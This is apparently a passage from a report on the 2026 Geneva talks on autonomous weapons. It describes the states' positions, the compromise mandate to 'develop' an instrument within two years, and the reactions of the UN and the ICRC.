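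Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. Austria had argued in September that another round of discussion without a clear aim would settle nothing. China had asked for a mandate every party could accept, and Britain had made a similar request.

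Russia uses two of the opponents' arguments that Crootof describes. Its delegate told the preparatory meeting in September that existing law fully applies to weapons with AI and that he saw no convincing reason for new restrictions. He also claimed that autonomous weapons have great advantages in reducing the harm of war, and wanted each state to decide how humans should control them. The United States also prefers national guidelines to international rules, and sought flexibility in the September text on how people exercise judgement, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

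The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise over the verb in the mandate. Some delegations objected to "negotiate". The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said that the parties had agreed on "develop" instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Other officials said "elaborate", and the Swiss foreign ministry's release, reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), refers to drafting an instrument. With any of these words, treaty supporters can announce that work on rules has begun, and opponents can maintain that they have not agreed to a treaty.

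Under the mandate, the expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have, including whether it should become a binding protocol to the convention. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and stressed that a binding result was still possible. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate a binding instrument immediately. It repeated its call for a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and for restrictions on all others.

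Thöni expects the talks to establish which weapons the law can prohibit and which it can only regulate. This is the weapon framing, which Crootof warned comes naturally in a forum on conventional weapons. Treaty supporters could take the subject to another forum, as states did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. There they could also write rules for decision-support software, and no single government could block them. But the United States and Russia have never joined the mine ban and might well stay out of a second treaty made the same way.
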